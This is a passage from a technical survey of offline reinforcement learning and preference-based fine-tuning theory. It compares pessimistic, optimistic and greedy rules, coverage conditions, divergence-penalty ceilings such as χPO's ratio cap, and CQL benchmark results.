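The minimax criterion is least informative when coverage is poor, which is the situation pessimism is meant for. With ten options, the upper bound drops below 1, the largest possible regret, only when every option has at least about 440 ratings. If one option has just a few ratings, the lower bound is a constant, and even a rule that ignores the data is within a constant factor of optimal. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the criterion is too weak to distinguish between the rules.

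### When every well-sampled option is bad

The pessimistic and optimistic rules perform very differently on particular problems. Suppose five options have 10,000 ratings each and five others have one rating each. The pessimistic rule picks a well-sampled option, and the optimistic rule picks a rarely rated one. If the well-sampled options are worth 0.8 and the rarely rated ones 0.2, the pessimistic rule gets 0.6 more than the optimistic rule. If the values are swapped, it gets 0.6 less.

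Xiao and colleagues derive upper bounds on regret that show what each rule needs from the data.

| Rule | The bound on its regret is small when |
|---|---|
| Pessimistic | some good option has many ratings |
| Optimistic | every option worse than some good option has many ratings |
| Greedy | some good option and every option worse than it have many ratings |

The optimistic rule can do well with no ratings of the best option, provided the data rule out the bad ones. In that case, pessimism keeps the learner choosing among options the data have shown to be bad.

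They also give a reason to expect this situation to be rare. Suppose the data contain unlimited ratings of $m$ options, chosen at random, and one rating of each of the others. The pessimistic rule then has a smaller regret bound than the optimistic rule unless the $m$ options are exactly the $m$ worst. With ten options and $m=5$, the chance of that is 1 in 252. With two options and $m=1$, it is 1 in 2.

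This argument depends on choosing the well-sampled options at random. Pessimism looks better if the data-collecting policy tends to produce good responses, and worse if it systematically avoids the best ones. The argument also compares upper bounds on regret, which may not be in the same order as the actual regrets.

Xiao and colleagues therefore ran simulations. In problems with 100 options, the pessimistic rule did best when they gave many ratings to either the best or the tenth-best option and spread the rest evenly. The optimistic rule did best when they gave very few ratings to the best option, or to the ten best, and spread the rest evenly over the others. With two options, the pessimistic and optimistic rules each did best on half of the problems. They also drew up to 10,000 problems for each number of options, with either a half or a quarter of the options well sampled. The share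 of problems on which the pessimistic rule did best rose quickly towards 100% as the number of options grew.

### No rule is best on every problem

Xiao and colleagues call a rule reasonable if its worst-case regret is within a constant factor of the minimax optimum. A more ambitious criterion would require a rule to do nearly as well on every problem as the best reasonable rule for that problem. They prove that no rule meets this criterion offline. For any rule, there is a problem on which its regret exceeds that of some reasonable rule by a factor that grows exponentially with $\sqrt{n_{\min}}$.

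The proof uses two options and two mirror-image problems. Option 1 is better in the first problem, and option 2 is better by the same amount in the second. A rule that picks option 1 unless option 2 has a clear lead does very well on the first problem and worse on the second. The unbiased rule picks whichever option has the higher estimate. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result on hypothesis tests, no rule has a better worst-case result across the two problems than the unbiased one. But on each problem, the rule biased toward the better option does far better than the unbiased one.

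Xiao and colleagues write that any rule that does well on one problem "suffers arbitrarily larger regret" on another. This claim is about the ratio of one rule's regret to another's. In their construction, the options differ by at least 0.5, and when the rarer option has 100 ratings, the unbiased rule picks the wrong one less than once in a million. The biased rule errs even less often, so the ratio is large, but neither loss matters in practice. The example with ten options is better evidence that the choice of rule matters, because the loss there is 0.6.

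They do find a criterion that favours pessimism. It measures regret relative to how hard it would be to estimate the best option's value if the learner were told which option is best. A large regret therefore counts for little if the best option has one rating and for a lot if it has 10,000. On every problem, the pessimistic rule's regret is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log n}$ times this difficulty, where $n$ is the total number of ratings. They show that no such bound holds for the optimistic and greedy rules.

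The criterion discounts exactly the cases in which pessimism does badly, so it can't settle whether pessimism is the right choice. Xiao and colleagues describe the criterion as only a characterization of pessimism, which does well when the data are informative about the best option's value.

### Return against regret

Jiang and Xie argue that one should generally judge an algorithm by the performance measure it uses. Xiao and colleagues measure regret, while the pessimistic rule maximises worst-case return. Let $\mathcal R$ be the set of reward functions that the data leave open. The two criteria are

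$$\max_\pi\min_{r\in\mathcal R}J_r(\pi)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_\pi\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big[\max_{\beta}J_r(\beta)-J_r(\pi)\Big].$$

If we know the reward function, the best achievable return $\max_\beta J_r(\beta)$ is a fixed number, so maximising return and minimising regret give the same policy. When several reward functions are possible, the best achievable return depends on which of them is true, so maximising worst-case return and minimising worst-case regret can give different policies. In the two-world example, maximising worst-case return gives $q=0$ with a guaranteed return of 0.6. Minimising worst-case regret gives $q=0.4$, which cuts the largest regret from 0.40 to 0.24 but also lowers the guaranteed return to 0.36. Jiang and Xie give a similar example, in which two options have equal worst-case regret and randomising between them halves it.

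They treat return versus regret as a design choice that should reflect our preferences. Regret makes sense if missing a much better response is as bad as producing a worse one, and return makes sense if the priority is to avoid bad outcomes. With preference data, worst-case return must mean worst-case improvement over a baseline such as the reference policy, while regret needs no baseline.

The two-world example makes gambling look more attractive than it usually is, because it has only one unseen response. Suppose there are $N$ unseen responses, of which at most one is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. If one of them is good, a learner that spreads probability $q$ evenly over them has a regret of $0.4+(0.6-1/N)q$. For $N\ge2$ this increases with $q$, so even a learner that minimises worst-case regret chooses the covered response. Language has astronomically many unseen responses, so a gamble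 needs some indication of which ones are promising. The fitted reward can provide this, although it may be wrong.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, allow the true rewards for each prompt to differ from the fitted ones by at most $\delta$ in total across all responses, and look for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. The worst case has a simple form even though the set of responses is enormous. The whole error $\delta$ falls on the single response with the largest value of $\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i$, where $\hat r_i$ is its fitted reward and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the policy gives it. That response has a high fitted reward and too little probability. Minimizing the worst-case regret therefore favors giving some probability to every response that might be the best.

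With two responses whose fitted rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, and with $\delta=0.5$, this gives the same regrets as the two-world example. If the error raises the weaker response to 1, the regret is $0.4(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability of the weaker response. If the error raises the stronger response to 1.1, the regret is $0.6q$. The best policy again has $q=0.4$. Maximising the worst-case return over the same set gives $q=0.5$, even though one response has a higher fitted reward. Wang and colleagues also attribute the difference to the regret version using the ranking of the fitted rewards, which the return version can ignore.

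The experiments used a held-out "gold" reward in place of the true one to score the trained models. The regret version peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 and 1.20 for two standard training algorithms, GRPO and PPO, and 0.79 for the version that maximises worst-case return. Maximising worst-case return, which is one form of pessimism, therefore did worse than the standard algorithms, which use none. This does not carry over directly to the pessimistic algorithms with coverage guarantees, because the set of possible errors here has a different shape. For a given prompt, it allows as large an error on a response that people have judged thousands of times as on one that nobody has judged. As $\delta$ grows, the regret-minimising policy approaches equal probability for every possible response, which for a language model would be mostly nonsense, so the results depend on choosing a sensible $\delta$.

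### Preferences without a reward

All of these limits assume that each response has a reward and that people's choices reflect it. Real preferences can violate this. People might prefer response A to C and C to B but be indifferent between A and B. No reward function produces that pattern, because A's reward would have to be both higher than B's and equal to it.

Without a reward to maximise, Huang and colleagues aim for the minimax winner, the policy that does best against its strongest competitor. If the policy class includes every way of randomising over responses, no competitor beats this policy more than half the time. They measure how far a learned policy falls short by the duality gap, which is $2(2p-1)$ when the strongest competitor beats the policy with probability $p$. The gap is 0 for a minimax winner and 2 for a policy that some competitor always beats.

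The theorems prove that single-policy coverage is no longer enough. The proof uses two problems that differ only in people's preferences. In each, the data cover a minimax winner, with a largest probability ratio of at most 2. Yet every algorithm has an expected duality gap of at least 1/8 on one of the problems, however many comparisons it gets and even if it knows that one of these two sets of preferences is the true one. The construction adapts an idea from results on offline learning in two-player games.

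A small example shows how this can happen. The reference policy outputs A and B half the time each and never outputs C. People are indifferent between A and B, and the data show this. In one world, people prefer A to C 75% of the time and always prefer C to B. In the other, A and B swap roles. A is a minimax winner in the first world because nothing beats it, and B is one in the second for the same reason. Each has a coverage coefficient of 2. But the data contain only comparisons between A and B, so they are identical in both worlds.

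If the learner always picks A, it does perfectly in one world, but in the other world people always prefer C to its answers. If it mixes A and B equally, it loses to C 62.5% of the time in both worlds. The safest policy gives each of the three responses probability one third, and some competitor still beats it about 58% of the time in either world, which is a duality gap of 1/3.

If a reward determined the preferences, the data would show which of A and B is better, regardless of C. Without a reward, how good A is depends on how it does against C, which no amount of data on A and B can show. This is still a limit on guarantees, because a learner that always picks A has a duality gap of zero in the world that favours A.

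Huang and colleagues recover a guarantee by assuming more coverage. Their iterative version of χPO has a small duality gap if, for any policy, the data cover some competitor that is nearly the strongest against it. This condition fails in the example because C is B's strongest competitor in one world and A's in the other.

Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, keep the weak coverage assumption but change the goal. They point out that earlier pessimistic methods for general preferences behave badly when the data have systematic gaps, and can fail to compete even with policies that the data cover adequately. The example shows how this can happen. Suppose the learner allows comparisons with C to come out in any way and maximises its worst case. Giving A and B probability is risky because C might always beat them, but giving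 C probability is also risky because A might always beat C. The learner gets its best worst case by giving C a probability of one half, although nobody has ever judged it.

Gupta and colleagues avoid this by restricting the competitors. Their learned policy is provably preferable to any competitor that uses only responses within the support of the data, meaning those the data-collecting policy could have produced. In the example, this leaves only A, B and mixtures of them, and people are indifferent among all of these. Any mixture of A and B therefore meets the guarantee, including the policy that always gives B. In the world that favours A, people would always prefer C to B, and the guarantee would still hold.

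## Ceilings that the training objective itself creates

The training objective can put an upper limit on a trained policy's value, though the theorems do not. A pessimistic algorithm may rule out responses that have no data. It may also limit how much it raises the probability of any one response, or how far the whole policy moves from the reference policy. The last two limits hold the policy back even when the fitted reward is perfect.

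### Responses without data

A learner that ranks responses by lower confidence bounds never picks an unrated response, which is why it passed over response C in the earlier example. The value of its choice therefore cannot exceed that of the best response somebody rated. Jiang and Xie describe pessimism in this setting as "staying within the current data distribution".

A training objective can also nearly exclude a response. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that subtracts each response's margin of error from its fitted reward $\hat r$. The algorithm then multiplies the response's probability under the reference policy by $e^{(\hat r-\text{margin})/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from that policy. Rarer responses have wider margins,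 and an extra margin of $5\beta$ cuts a response's probability by a factor of about 150. A response with probability zero under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its reward.

This ceiling can be very low. Suppose the rewards of the reference policy's responses to a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the data contain one comparison of two responses per prompt. A learner restricted to those two responses would average only $0.56\sigma$ above the reference policy's mean reward, even if it always chose the better one. The best of 100 responses would average about $2.5\sigma$ above that mean, and the best of 10,000 about $3.9\sigma$.

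Exclusion disappears once the learner generalizes across responses, as it did for the answer with both a source and an example.

### A cap on probability ratios

Let $w(a)=\pi(a\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)$ be the factor by which a policy changes a response's probability. χPO's objective amounts to maximising average reward minus $\beta$ times two measures of distance from the reference policy. One is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\ln w$ over the policy's own responses. The other is the χ²-divergence, half the average of $(w-1)^2$ over the reference policy's responses, which equals $(C^\pi-1)/2$.

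Huang and colleagues study the ideal policy for this objective, the one that would score best if the true reward were known. Their Proposition 4.2 bounds its ratios, up to a constant factor, by

$$w(a)\;\lesssim\;1+\frac{R_{\max}}{\beta},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the range of the true reward. With the KL penalty alone, the corresponding bound is $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$. Both are tight in general, again up to constants.

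A short argument gives the bound. If a response $a$ has a ratio above 1, some other response $b$ must have a ratio below 1, because probabilities sum to one. Moving a little probability from $a$ to $b$ cannot improve the score of an ideal policy. The move costs at most $R_{\max}$ in reward per unit of probability and saves $\beta[\phi(w_a)-\phi(w_b)]$ in penalty, where $\phi(w)=w+\ln w$. So

$$\phi(w_a)\le\phi(w_b)+\frac{R_{\max}}{\beta}\le 1+\frac{R_{\max}}{\beta},$$

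and $w_a\le\phi(w_a)$ when $w_a$ is above 1. For the KL penalty alone, $\phi$ is the logarithm, so the same steps limit $\ln w_a$ to $R_{\max}/\beta$.

When $R_{\max}$ is ten times $\beta$, the caps are 11 and about 22,000. Suppose one response has probability one in a million under the reference policy and a reward $10\beta$ higher than every other response. The ideal χPO policy gives it a probability of about 9 in a million. This policy is computed from the true reward, so the ceiling limits capability even when no evidence is missing.

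The ceiling rises with the amount of data. When no particular comparator is chosen, the recommended $\beta$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, so $R_{\max}/\beta$ grows like $\sqrt n$ and four times as many comparisons double it. This growth is slow for very rare responses. For the ideal policy to give the one-in-a-million response half of its probability, $\beta$ must be about 50,000 times smaller than in the example, which requires 2.5 billion times as much data at the recommended setting. A developer can choose a smaller $\beta$ without collecting more data, but this weakens the floor relative to the reference policy.

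The cap limits losses as well as gains. Huang and colleagues give an example with two rare responses, one excellent and one worthless, each with probability $1/(2n)$ under the reference policy. With $n=10{,}000$ and $\beta=1/\sqrt n$, the cap is 101, so the trained policy gives neither response more than about 0.5%. This protects the policy when the fitted reward favours the worthless response, but it also keeps the excellent response rare when the fitted reward is right.

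Whether a trained network obeys the cap is less certain. The χPO theorem assumes that implied rewards are at most $V_{\max}$, which keeps the ratios of every policy in the class below roughly $V_{\max}/\beta$. Huang and colleagues concede that this bounds every policy's coverage coefficient in advance and so might seem to make the problem trivial, but they say a bound derived that way would be looser than theirs. They add that no comparable assumption is available for DPO, whose ideal policy can have ratios of order $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$. The clipping in χPO's objective, however, acts only on pairs in the data, so a large network could satisfy the objective and still put too much probability on a response outside the data.

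### Penalties with and without a cap

The ratio cap depends on the choice of penalty. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, analyse a family that includes the KL and χ² penalties. An f-divergence is the average of $f(w)$ over the reference policy's responses, for a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$. For many choices of $f$, they give the ideal policy in closed form,

$$w(a)=(f')^{-1}\!\left(\frac{r^\star(x,a)-\lambda(x)}{\beta}\right),$$

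where $\lambda(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.

The argument about moving probability works for the whole family and gives $f'(w_a)\le f'(1)+R_{\max}/\beta$. This inequality caps the ratio if $f'$ grows without limit, but if $f'$ levels off, it restricts nothing once $\beta$ is small enough. For example, forward KL, the average of $\ln(1/w)$ over the reference policy's responses, has $f'(w)=-1/w$, which never rises more than 1 above its value at $w=1$, so the cap disappears when $R_{\max}$ reaches $\beta$.

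The table shows the probability that each ideal policy gives to the one-in-a-million response that is $10\beta$ better than the rest.

| Penalty | $f'(w)$ | Probability of the rare response |
|---|---|---|
| χ² | $w-1$ | 0.0011% |
| χ² plus KL, as in χPO | $w+\ln w$ | 0.0009% |
| KL | $1+\ln w$ | 2.2% |
| Forward KL | $-1/w$ | 90% |
| Jensen-Shannon | $\ln\frac{2w}{1+w}$ | over 99.99% |

The same $\beta$ does not mean the same strength in each row, so the percentages alone are less informative than how they change as the response becomes rarer. If its reference probability falls to one in a billion, the first three figures shrink by a factor of about a thousand, while the last two hardly change. Forward KL penalises a policy for moving probability away from the reference policy's usual responses, and adds little further penalty for moving it to a rare one.

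### The most a divergence budget allows

A limit on the policy's overall distance from the reference policy caps its value too. Let $\bar r(x)$ be the reference policy's average true reward on a prompt, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of true reward around $\bar r(x)$ over the reference policy's responses. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}})&=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(w-1)(r^\star-\bar r)\big]\\
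&\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(w-1)^2\big]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(r^\star-\bar r)^2\big]}\\
&=\sigma\sqrt{C^\pi-1}.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because weighting the reference policy's responses by $w$ gives the new policy's average. Subtracting $\bar r$ changes nothing, since $w-1$ averages to zero on every prompt. The second line is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The third line holds because $w$ has mean 1 and mean square $C^\pi$ over the reference policy's responses, so its variance is $C^\pi-1$. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a slightly looser form, with $C^\pi$ in place of $C^\pi-1$, as a general rule for relating averages under different distributions.

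The estimation error in the χPO theorem also grows like $\sqrt{C^\pi}$, so limiting $C^\pi$ reduces both the possible error and the possible improvement by about the same factor.

The penalty in χPO fixes such a budget indirectly. Take the ideal policy, with improvement $G$ over the reference policy, and mix in a little of the reference policy. To first order, shifting a share $\epsilon$ of the probability back loses $\epsilon G$ in reward and saves at least $\epsilon\beta(C^\pi-1)$ in penalty. Since the policy is ideal, the loss must be at least as large as the saving, so $G\ge\beta(C^\pi-1)$. Together with $G\le\sigma\sqrt{C^\pi-1}$, this gives

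$$G\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\beta}.$$

With $\beta=\sigma$, no amount of information about the true reward lets the ideal policy improve by more than $\sigma$.

The counterpart for a KL budget is

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

It needs a condition on the upper tail of the reward, that on every prompt and for every $\lambda>0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\lambda(r^\star-\bar r)}\big]\le e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

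A normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ meets this with equality. By the Donsker-Varadhan inequality, a standard result about KL divergence, $\lambda$ times the improvement is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the left-hand side. The improvement is therefore at most $\mathrm{KL}/\lambda+\lambda\sigma^2/2$, and choosing $\lambda=\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}/\sigma$ gives the formula.

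When excellent responses are rare, the tail condition can fail, and a policy can then improve a lot with only a small KL divergence from the reference policy. Suppose a single response with probability one in a million is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, so that $\sigma=0.001$. A policy that gives this response 1% of the time has a KL divergence of only 0.08. The KL formula would allow an improvement of $0.4\sigma$, but the true improvement is $10\sigma$. The χ² formula still holds because it needs no tail condition. With the policy's coverage coefficient of about 101, it allows exactly the $10\sigma$ improvement that the policy achieves.

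### One prompt with normally distributed reward

Suppose the reference policy's rewards on one prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and no response may become more than ten times as likely. The best policy then gives only the highest-reward tenth of the reference policy's responses, each ten times as often as before. Its average reward is $1.755\sigma$ above the reference policy's.

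That policy has a coverage coefficient of 10 and a KL divergence of $\ln 10\approx2.3$, and no policy under the cap exceeds either value. The budget formulas therefore give ceilings of $\sigma\sqrt{9}=3\sigma$ for χ² and $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln10}\approx2.1\sigma$ for KL. Both are correct but looser than the ratio cap's ceiling, because these budgets also allow policies that raise the probability of a few responses by far more than a factor of ten.

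| Ratio cap | Best policy under the cap | KL formula | χ² formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.755\sigma$ | $2.1\sigma$ | $3\sigma$ |
| 100 | $2.67\sigma$ | $3.0\sigma$ | $9.9\sigma$ |
| 1,000 | $3.37\sigma$ | $3.7\sigma$ | $32\sigma$ |

Other reward distributions reach the χ² formula's ceiling, though it looks loose for this one. Suppose one response in ten has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0, so the reference policy averages 0.1 and $\sigma$ is 0.3. A policy that gives only the good responses improves by 0.9, which is exactly the $3\sigma$ that the χ² formula allows. The KL formula's ceiling of $2.1\sigma$ would be too low in this case, because the reward fails the tail condition.

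The table also shows that more data raises the ceiling slowly. At the recommended $\beta$, going from a cap of 10 to a cap of 100 takes about 120 times as many comparisons, and the best average rises by less than $\sigma$. But a cap doesn't lower the ceiling if the best response is already common. With a cap of 10, a response that the reference policy gives one time in ten can receive all the probability.

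### Fast guarantees for a lower target

Zhao and colleagues measure success by the penalised score, reward minus penalty, and prove guarantees that look much better than those in the earlier sections. For penalties with a strongly convex $f$, meaning that $f''$ is at least some $\alpha>0$ everywhere, they need only about $1/(\alpha\beta\varepsilon)$ ratings to come within a small $\varepsilon$ of the best penalised score, ignoring the dependence on the size of the reward class. Strong convexity holds for the χ² penalty but not for KL. They need no coverage condition, and their algorithm uses no pessimistic estimate of the reward. They also extend the result to comparisons.

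Their explanation is that such a penalty keeps both the ideal and learned policies close to the reference policy. The ratio bound is consistent with this, since strong convexity caps the ratio at $1+R_{\max}/(\alpha\beta)$. The learner reaches its target quickly because the penalty has lowered it.

The cost of coverage returns when we ask about true value. Let $D(\pi)$ be the divergence of a comparator from the reference policy. The ideal policy's penalised score is at least $J(\pi)-\beta D(\pi)$, so the learned policy satisfies

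$$J(\hat\pi)\ge J(\pi)-\beta D(\pi)-\varepsilon.$$

To keep the middle term below $\varepsilon$, we need $\beta=\varepsilon/D(\pi)$, which makes the number of ratings needed proportional to $D(\pi)/\varepsilon^2$. For χ², $D(\pi)$ is $(C^\pi-1)/2$, so for distant comparators that number grows with $C^\pi/\varepsilon^2$, as in the χPO theorem.

In one simulation, Zhao and colleagues built reference policies that put extra probability on the options with the lowest rewards. Under the χ² penalty, the shortfall in penalised score was almost the same for all the reference policies once the samples were large enough, while under KL a consistent gap remained. But each reference policy has its own ideal policy, so a learner that starts from a poor reference policy can be very close to its ideal and still have a much lower true value than a learner that starts from a good one.

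For KL, they prove that the number of ratings needed must depend on coverage. On the hardest problems, it grows in proportion to $C/(\beta\varepsilon)$ when $\varepsilon$ is small, where $C$ is the largest probability ratio of the ideal policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, that ratio can be as high as $e^{1/\beta}$, which matches Huang and colleagues' cap. This ceiling is much higher than the one for χ² at the same $\beta$, so the ideal policy is harder to learn.

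### Starting again from a new reference policy

All these ceilings are distances from the reference policy, so replacing the reference policy moves them. In the normal example, suppose the policy that gives the top tenth becomes the new reference policy and a cap of 10 applies again. The best result is now the top hundredth of the original responses, $2.67\sigma$ above the original average, and a third round reaches $3.37\sigma$. If the best people's answers average $3\sigma$ above the original model's, matching them takes three rounds. The gains shrink because the new reference policy's responses are more alike, with a standard deviation of $0.41\sigma$ after the first round.

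Repeated rounds can also need far fewer comparisons. Reaching the top millionth in one round means competing with a policy whose coverage coefficient is $10^6$, which takes about $10^8$ comparisons for an accuracy of 0.1. Six rounds with a coefficient of 10 each can reach the same point. If each round must be accurate to a sixth of 0.1, each needs about 36,000 comparisons, for a total of 216,000. Both estimates omit the constants in the χPO bound.

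This arithmetic assumes that each round's policy is a good starting point for the next, which the guarantees do not ensure. A floor from the first round limits how far the average reward falls below that of the top tenth. A policy that always gives the same fairly good answer could meet that floor, and the second round would then have nothing to select from.

Each round also needs judgements of the new policy's responses. If a developer resets the reference policy but reuses the original comparisons, the penalty allows ratios of up to 100 relative to the policy that generated the data, so the ceiling rises. But the evidence is unchanged, so the second policy has only the weak floor of a policy far from that data.

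Fresh judgements remove the errors in the fitted reward, but the ceiling moves only if the developer also lowers $\beta$ or changes the reference policy. Wu and colleagues propose algorithms that collect a new comparison in every round, using the current policy's responses, but keep the penalty tied to the original reference policy. For one of them, the total shortfall in penalised score over $T$ rounds grows only like $\log T$, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. The policy therefore approaches the penalised ideal, but the original cap still applies.

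Many standard training algorithms limit how far each update can move the policy. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) describes trust-region methods, which bound the KL divergence of each update, and clipping methods, which limit each response's probability ratio. These limits don't cap the final policy, because changes accumulate across updates. If every update could raise a response's probability by 20%, 76 updates would raise it about a millionfold. The limits do slow training, and according to *DCPO* (2025), a fixed ratio limit restricts exploration most where the old policy gives little probability. A 20% rise adds ten percentage points to a response with probability 0.5, but only 0.02 points to one with probability 0.001.

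### Methods without a ceiling

A learner that simply maximises a fitted reward has no ceiling below the best policy in its class. Pessimism does not always impose one either. Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic algorithm can put all its probability on a response that the reference policy never gives, and FREEHAND can do the same if its class of reward functions is restricted enough. Both discount uncertain rewards without penalising distance from the reference policy, so a reward model that extrapolates confidently can move the learned policy arbitrarily far from it, for better or worse.

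In theory, DPO has a ceiling, the KL cap of $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, but training may not enforce the KL penalty that produces it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, expand the DPO loss around the starting point, where the policy equals the reference policy. One term raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. A second, squared term acts as the regularizer, and its gradient matches that of the KL divergence up to a constant if the compared responses come from the current policy.

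In offline training, the compared responses come from the reference policy instead. Once the trained policy has moved away from the reference policy, the squared term restrains only the kinds of response that the reference policy produces. It can also lower the probability of both responses in a pair. Nguyen and colleagues show that the lost probability shifts to responses outside the reference distribution, and that this effect strengthens as the trained policy moves further away.

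They illustrate this with four responses that have probabilities 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 under the reference policy and rewards 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. The ideal KL-penalised policy gives the best response a probability of 18% at $\beta=1$ and more than 99.9% at $\beta=0.05$. When $\beta$ is large, the squared term pushes the policy in almost the same direction as a true KL penalty. As $\beta$ shrinks, the two directions diverge quickly and can even become opposite.

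Their remedy weights each comparison by how much more likely its two responses are under the current policy than under the reference policy, and caps the weights to keep the estimate stable. Without the cap, the weighted squared term has the same gradient as the KL penalty on average, provided that the two policies can produce the same responses. But the data set is finite, and reweighting can't add responses that the reference policy never happened to produce.

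## Experiments where the true reward is known

A video game or simulated robot task gives the true score of any policy, so researchers can record one policy's behavior, train another on the recording and compare their scores. If the data limited capability to the recorded policy's level, the trained policy would never score higher.

The level of the data can mean the average score of the recorded runs or the score of the best run. A policy can beat the average by copying the better runs, so beating the best run is stronger evidence against a ceiling on what training can produce. The comparator policy in the theorems may score even higher than the best run, because the data can cover a policy well without containing a run that scores as high.

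### Combining parts of mediocre runs

Suppose a delivery robot crosses two rooms joined by one door. In half of the recorded runs, it takes a good route through the first room, with a reward of 5, and a bad route through the second, with a reward of 1. In the other half it does the reverse. Every run scores 6, but a policy that takes both good routes scores 10. Combining good parts of different trajectories is called stitching, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why algorithms that learn values can do it. Such an algorithm works backwards, using the runs that did well in the second room to estimate the reward available from the door onwards, then adding this to the reward of each route through the first. A pessimistic version that subtracts a margin of error of 0.5 per room estimates the combined policy's reward at 9, so the provable floor is 3 above the best score in the data.

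Jiang and Xie distinguish coverage of whole trajectories from coverage of states and actions, where a state is the situation in which the learner acts. The data cover this policy in the second sense. Each good route makes up half of the recorded choices in its room, so the combined policy takes it twice as often as it appears in the data. The ratio for whole runs is infinite because no recorded run follows the policy. If the robot had picked routes at random through ten rooms, the ratio would be 2 for each choice and 1,024 for the whole run. Methods that reweight whole runs need an amount of data that grows with the whole-run ratio, while methods that learn values can avoid this.

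The Ant Maze tasks in D4RL, a widely used collection of recorded data sets, require stitching together parts of different trajectories. AIhub's *Offline reinforcement learning* (2021) describes data in which a simulated ant moves at random and no single trajectory solves the maze, so any policy that reaches the goal outperforms every recorded run. In *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), a conservative algorithm trained on randomly generated schedules also improved on the individual schedules in its data, which is consistent with stitching.

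Stitching works only if different runs reach the same state, or states that the learner treats alike. In text, the state is everything written so far, so two responses that begin differently never reach the same state. A language model can combine their good parts only by generalizing across similar passages.

### Pessimistic training on standard benchmarks

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced CQL, a pessimistic method that became a standard baseline. CQL estimates the total reward that follows each action. During training, it lowers the estimates for actions the current policy favours and raises those for actions in the data. If this adjustment is strong enough, the estimated value of the learned policy is a lower bound on its true value.

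Kumar and colleagues show that this amounts to a penalty on the policy. At each state, the penalty is proportional to

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a\mid s)}-1\right),$$

which is twice the χ²-divergence at that state. A heavy penalty can therefore hold the policy near the data in the same way as χPO's.

Their guarantee compares the learned policy with the one that generated the data. Let $\Delta$ be the learned policy's advantage in a model of the task built from the data, and let $e$ be the sampling error. With high probability,

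$$J(\hat\pi)\ge J(\pi_{\text{data}})+\Delta-e.$$

If $\Delta$ is 8, the learned policy is at least 5 better when $e$ is 3, but could be up to 2 worse when $e$ is 10. Like the earlier lower bounds, this one sets no upper limit on the improvement.

Kumar and colleagues report that CQL often reached 2 to 5 times the final return of earlier offline methods. This compares algorithms, so it does not show how far CQL exceeded its data. According to their project page, *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline RL*, they later updated the results for a newer version of D4RL.

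In a much larger comparison, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 data sets and scored them relative to the data. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 1 matches the average recorded run, so a policy can score above 1 and still fall short of the best run. For example, if a random policy gets a reward of 0, half the recorded runs get 50 and the other half get 100, copying only the better runs gives a score of 1.33.

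CQL ranked last overall on the continuous-control tasks, such as moving simulated robots. On Atari video games it came third, behind two forms of behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions. The better of the two cloned only the higher-scoring runs. Omi and colleagues checked their CQL result by running the original CQL code on overlapping data sets, and it did about as well as their tuned version.

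These rankings do not show that CQL can't outperform the data it learns from. One of Omi and colleagues' two summary measures, the optimality gap, counts only shortfalls below 1, the score of the average recorded run, so it ignores any improvement beyond that. The rankings also depend on the choice of data sets. When Omi and colleagues drew ten continuous-control data sets at random, a method other than the overall winner came first in about a quarter of the draws.

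Other comparisons also find that cloning does well. *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that plain cloning generally beat CQL on V-D4RL, where policies see images instead of exact positions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that cloning with a more flexible kind of policy does about as well as many offline methods on D4RL. When cloning does as well as pessimistic training on a benchmark, there is little evidence that the pessimistic algorithm made good use of the reward.

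*Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) connects weak results to excessive caution. It found that learned value estimates were accurate somewhat beyond the recorded actions and pointed to better ones. Results were limited by how the algorithm proposed actions. The policy chose among actions sampled from a model of the data, and this model was too narrow to propose the better ones. Widening the model allowed more stitching.

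Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use rewards over several recorded steps to make conservative estimates less pessimistic. They report a policy at least as good as the data policy and a near-optimality guarantee, a combination they say earlier conservative methods could not achieve. Their method also beat existing single-step methods on D4RL. Its estimates lie closer to the value of the data policy, so it reduced pessimism while staying tied to the data.

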